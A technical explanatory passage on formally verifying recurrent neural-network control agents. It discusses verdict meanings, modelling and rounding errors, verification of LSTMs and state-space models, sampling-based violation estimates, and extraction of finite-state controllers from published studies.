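A True verdict means that every execution of the model satisfies the specification. A False verdict means that at least one execution violates it, but does not show how often the agent fails. An Unknown verdict is not evidence either way. The bounds may be too loose, the search too shallow or the time limit too short, and another attempt could end in True or False.

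Papers present these verdicts differently. In Hosseini and colleagues' tables, a white cell means Unknown for Cart Pole and Pendulum but True for Lunar Lander. The survey by Marzari and colleagues has a more serious ambiguity. For methods that over-approximate a network's outputs, it defines a violation as the whole computed set being unsafe. If the computed outputs range from 0 to 10 and any output above 9 is unsafe, there is no violation by this definition. But the agent may well output 9.5, so the verdict should be Unknown.

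A verdict also depends on the exact starting states. The Cart Pole proofs, for example, don't cover a pole that starts one degree off the vertical. The paper gives the vertical angle as θ = π/2, although the requirement limits θ to at most π/10. Taken literally, these values would make every execution fail at step 0. The requirement presumably measures the angle from the vertical, but the paper doesn't state this.

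An engineer can test a False verdict by replaying the failing execution on the real machine, but can gain confidence in a True verdict only by checking the assumptions behind the model.

### From the model to the real environment

Hosseini and colleagues replaced the sines and cosines in their test environments with linear pieces, but they don't report how many pieces they used or how large the error was. They also don't claim that the simplified environments include every move of the originals. Their verdicts therefore apply to the simplified environments, and the paper gives no guarantee that they hold even for the original simulators.

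An enclosure would provide that guarantee. Between 0 and 0.4 radians, for example, sin θ is never below the line 0.9735θ and never more than 0.0041 above it. A model that replaces sin θ with the line is slightly wrong almost everywhere, but a model that allows every value from 0.9735θ to 0.9735θ + 0.0041 always includes the correct one. The verifier can treat the extra 0.0041 as another disturbance, like wind.

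If the model encloses every step in this way, every real execution is also an execution of the model, so a True verdict for any LTL formula, bounded or unbounded, also holds for the real executions. A False verdict may not, because the failing execution might use values that never occur. The enclosure must include the observations too. The Pendulum agent observes positions that are sines and cosines of the angle, so an error in these values also enters the agent's memory.

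Sirman and colleagues use an enclosure in their proof about antibiotic doses. The condition on the network contains exponentials with irrational values, so they replace each one with a lower and an upper bound, which the proof assistant has to confirm. Choosing the wrong bound would make the drug's peak look too low and could allow an overdose. The paper's text assigns the bounds to the wrong cases, but the specification in its appendix assigns them correctly. Even with correct bounds, the proof is about a model that treats the body as a single volume, and Sirman and colleagues note that more accurate models of the drug exist.

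Without an enclosure, one might hope that a small error in each step does little harm. Suppose the model and the real system differ by at most ε after one step from the same state, and each step multiplies any existing difference by at most L. After t steps they differ by at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹)

The table gives this limit for ε = 0.001.

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
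| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.01 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 | over 10³⁹ |

Over infinite time, the limit is useful only if L is below 1. An upright pole that nothing corrects does not meet this condition, because a small lean grows into a larger one. An agent that chooses between "left" and "right" may have no valid L, because a tiny difference can change its action.

Invariants can avoid this problem, because proving one only requires checking a single step. Suppose the model halves x at each step, and the invariant is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. Every successor lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which leaves a margin of 0.5. An error of up to that size at every step can't take x outside the invariant, however long the system runs. If the model instead leaves x unchanged, the same set is still an invariant but has no margin, and an error of 0.001 in the same direction at each step takes x from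 0 to beyond 1 after 1,001 steps. A published invariant would therefore be more useful if it came with its margin.

Lassos have no margin for error, since they depend on a joint state repeating exactly. If the real system returns to a slightly different state, it may drift away from the loop and reach the target. To refute "eventually" for the real system, the verifier would need a region around the loop that the real system can stay in.

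Marzari and colleagues list this mismatch among the open problems. They ask whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, the closed loop or a whole set of possible environments. An enclosure amounts to such a set, but someone still has to establish that the real environment belongs to it and will stay in it as parts wear out.

### Rounding

The proofs in the previous sections use real numbers, but computers round them. The earlier system that starts at 1 and halves at every step never reaches 0 in real arithmetic, but in ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it reaches 0 after 150 steps, because the smallest positive number in that format is 2⁻¹⁴⁹.

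An "eventually" property can fail in a similar way. Suppose an agent adds 1 to its memory at every step and acts once the count exceeds 20 million. It always acts eventually in real arithmetic, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic the count stops at 16,777,216, because the computer can't store the next whole number and rounds the sum back down. The agent never acts, even though the proof that it does is valid for real numbers.

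Trained agents are unlikely to fail in exactly these ways, but rounding can still change their decisions. If the scores for "left" and "right" are almost equal, the order in which the computer adds the terms may determine which is higher. The verifier and the deployed agent may add them in different orders.

The solver also rounds. Hosseini and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial MILP solver, and their paper doesn't discuss rounding. If a solver accepts δ = 0.00001 as 0, the big-M constraint y ≤ uδ with an upper bound of u = 10,000 allows an inactive ReLU to output up to 0.1 instead of 0. This kind of error adds executions and can cause a false alarm. Rounding in the solver's other calculations can also hide a real violation and make the verifier return an unsound True.

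If rounding changes the next joint state by less than an invariant's margin, the rounded system also stays inside the invariant. The verifier can also round its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, and a separate program can check the final proof in exact arithmetic.

In the antibiotic proof, Sirman and colleagues wrote the safety condition with "<" instead of "≤" because their solver, Marabou, can't handle the strict inequality that results from negating "≤". But a patient whose concentration is exactly at the limit fails the strict condition even with a dose of zero. For concentrations in the top one per cent of the safe range, they therefore require only that the dose stay below a small threshold, and they count any such dose as zero. The network always outputs a dose slightly above zero, so whoever deploys it must make sure these tiny doses are not given.

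The proof assistant also accepts Marabou's result as an axiom, without checking it. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge that a bug in the solver could invalidate the whole proof. They want the solver to produce a certificate that the proof assistant can check, as some other tools already do.

### Larger networks and other kinds of memory

The largest agent that Hosseini and colleagues tested has two recurrent layers of 32 units. They write that their formulation also fits LSTMs and state-space models such as Mamba, but all their agents with memory use plain recurrent layers.

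LSTMs are difficult to verify because they multiply variables together. A gate f between 0 and 1 determines how much of an old memory value c to keep, and the product f × c is not piecewise-linear. If c lies between −1 and 1 and the verifier uses the tightest linear bounds for the whole range, then at f = 0.5 and c = 0 the bounds allow anything from −0.5 to 0.5, although the product is 0. Splitting the range gives tighter bounds but adds binary variables at every step.

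A simple state-space model would be easier to check. It updates its memory by h′ = Ah + Bo with fixed matrices A and B, which is linear and needs no binary variables. In Mamba, however, the update weights depend on the input, so the update again contains products of variables.

Transformers are hard to check because their attention is non-linear and because, as Marzari and colleagues point out, they work on histories of varying length instead of a recurrent state. If the agent keeps only the last 100 observations, those can serve as its hidden state. If it keeps the whole history, the joint state grows at every step and can never repeat, so an ordinary lasso search won't find anything.

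For an agent run by a large language model, a verifier can check only the surrounding program and assume that the model may produce any output. If the program blocks every unapproved payment, the verifier can prove "no payment before approval" for a model of any size. It can't prove that the agent ever finishes a task, because the assumption allows a model that never produces anything useful. It also can't show that an approved payment is sensible.

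### Estimating how often violations occur

Marzari and colleagues classify verification methods by whether they examine single decisions or several steps, and by the strength of their guarantees. Formal guarantees can be sound, or both sound and complete, while probabilistic ones allow some chance of a violation or of a wrong result. Only one of the formal methods in their table covers several steps. Their survey doesn't cite the 2019, 2023 and 2025 papers on recurrent agents, so it understates what formal methods have achieved for executions of several steps.

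Marzari and Marchesini's method, RNN-ProVe, is probabilistic and examines single decisions. Besides the problems of infeasible hidden states and #P-hardness discussed earlier, they object that "safe" or "unsafe" hides large differences between policies that fail often and policies that almost never do. RNN-ProVe therefore estimates how common violations are:

1. During training, it records which hidden states the agent has in each state of the environment.
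2. It trains a second network, a classifier, to predict whether a given hidden state is feasible in a given environment state.
3. For the environment state of interest, it draws many candidate hidden states and keeps those the classifier accepts.
4. It runs the agent once on each of these, with the matching observation, and reports the share that lead to an undesired action.

The error bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent samples is likely to be from the true average. To keep the sampling error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, the method needs at least

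N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. Marzari and Marchesini add the classifier's measured error and an allowance for the uncertainty in that measurement. In their example, a classifier error of 1 per cent and two allowances of 2 per cent each give a total margin of 5 percentage points. For an overall confidence of 99.9 per cent, this takes about 10,400 accepted hidden states and as many test cases for the classifier.

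The tested agents use a GRU, a recurrent layer with smooth gates like those of an LSTM. In one task, an agent moves through a grid and must not choose an action that leads to a collision. In the other, two agents must both push a box when they stand in front of it. The table shows the results with a million candidates and 99 per cent confidence. The last column gives the rate without the classifier.

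| Task | GRU units | Estimated violations | Margin (percentage points) | All hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.42% | 1.00 | 23.87% |
| Navigation, 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.37% | 1.05 | 21.24% |
| Navigation, 16 × 16 | 12 | 0.79% | 2.61 | 4.94% |
| Box pushing, 10 × 10 | 16 | 1.18% | 1.76 | – |
| Box pushing, 20 × 20 | 32 | 1.73% | 2.12 | – |

On the smallest grid, Marzari and Marchesini could also determine the feasible hidden states exactly. A slower method then gave a rate of 1.44 per cent, very close to the estimate. The rate was much higher without the classifier, which supports their point that impossible hidden states can produce many false alarms.

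That criticism applies to boxes but not to recursive MILP, which follows whole paths from the initial states.

In three of the five tasks the margin is larger than the estimate, so those results are compatible with no violations. Halving a sampling error takes four times as many samples, and an error of 0.01 percentage points at 99 per cent confidence would take about 265 million samples. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare violations are hard to estimate this way. They also restrict the method to environments with discrete states, observations and actions.

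### What the error bound leaves out

The theorem is about the share of *all* hidden states that are feasible and lead to a violation, but the method computes the share of *accepted* hidden states that lead to one. On the 8 × 8 grid, the classifier accepted about 11 per cent of the candidates, and 13.37 per cent of those led to a violation. If the candidates come evenly from the whole range, that is about 1.5 per cent of all hidden states. The two figures differ by nearly 12 percentage points, far more than the stated margin of 1.05. The share of accepted states is probably more useful, but the theorem as stated doesn't bound its error.

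The classifier's accuracy can also be misleading. Marzari and Marchesini measure it on recorded data held back from training, but the method applies the classifier to new candidates. Suppose only 10,000 of a million candidates are feasible, and the classifier is right 99 per cent of the time on both kinds. It would accept 9,900 feasible states and 9,900 infeasible ones, so half of the accepted states would be infeasible. The close match on the smallest grid suggests this didn't happen there, but the larger tasks have no such check.

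The result would not be the probability of a crash even if the classifier were perfect, because the method counts all accepted hidden states equally, although the agent may reach some in almost every run and others hardly ever. For the box-pushing team, the method reports the worst agent's failure rate. If two agents each fail on 1.7 per cent of their histories, the rate at which one or both fail could be as high as 3.4 per cent.

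The estimate also applies to one decision at a time. If an agent had a 1 per cent chance of a violation at each decision, and the decisions were independent, it would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one violation in 100 decisions. Real decisions aren't independent, because each one affects what the agent observes and remembers next. The chance of a violation over a whole execution could therefore be higher or lower than this calculation gives.

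Sampling can't establish □p either. If 100,000 independent samples contain no violation, one can be 99 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 46 violations per million decisions, but □p allows none. Such estimates are still useful for comparing policies or finding where they fail. On the 8 × 8 grid, for example, Marzari and Marchesini mapped the violations and found them concentrated in particular cells near obstacles.

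### Replacing the memory with a finite one

In *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) simplify the agent before checking whole executions. They extract a finite-state controller, which has a small number of memory nodes instead of a vector of real numbers. The method covers executions without a time limit, although Marzari and colleagues' survey classifies it as one for single decisions.

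The extraction inserts a small network that compresses the hidden state into B values, each −1, 0 or 1. With B = 3 there are at most 27 combinations, and each one that occurs becomes a memory node. Carr and colleagues then simulate the agent and record which node it moves to after each action and observation. The controller looks up its next node in a table built from these records and takes its action probabilities from the original network.

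The next step is to combine the controller with a POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), a finite model of the environment in which the agent sees only part of the state and every transition has a known probability. This gives a finite probabilistic system, and a standard model checker can calculate how likely that system is to satisfy an LTL formula.

If the probability is too low, the procedure identifies the decisions that matter most for the failure. If the controller makes those decisions almost at random, the procedure trains the network further on those situations. Otherwise it adds memory nodes. In the paper's example, three states look identical to the agent. A one-node controller that always moves up reaches the goal with a probability of one third, while a two-node controller can meet the required 90 per cent.

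The largest test was a navigation task with 160,000 environment states. The extracted controller had nine memory nodes and a 98 per cent probability of reaching the target without hitting an obstacle. Another tool supplied a comparison for six small mazes and grids. In four of them, the controllers came within about 2 per cent of the best known values, as Carr and colleagues claim for their controllers in general, but in the other two the expected cost was 9 or 10 per cent higher.

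The guarantee applies to the extracted controller, not to the original network. Two hidden states that lead the network to different actions may be grouped into the same node, where the controller must treat them alike. The simulations may also miss a rare transition that the network would make. The simplest way to keep the guarantee is to run the controller instead of the network, and Carr and colleagues' procedure outputs the controller as the final policy.

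The verdict still depends on the assumption that a finite model describes the environment accurately. Such a model suits a robot on a grid, but Cart Pole's positions and velocities are real numbers, and dividing them into cells introduces a new modelling error. Carr and colleagues also need a probability for every transition. If the real wind blows more often than it does in the model, the 98 per cent figure no longer applies, whereas a proof for a non-deterministic environment holds no matter how often gusts occur, provided the model includes them.
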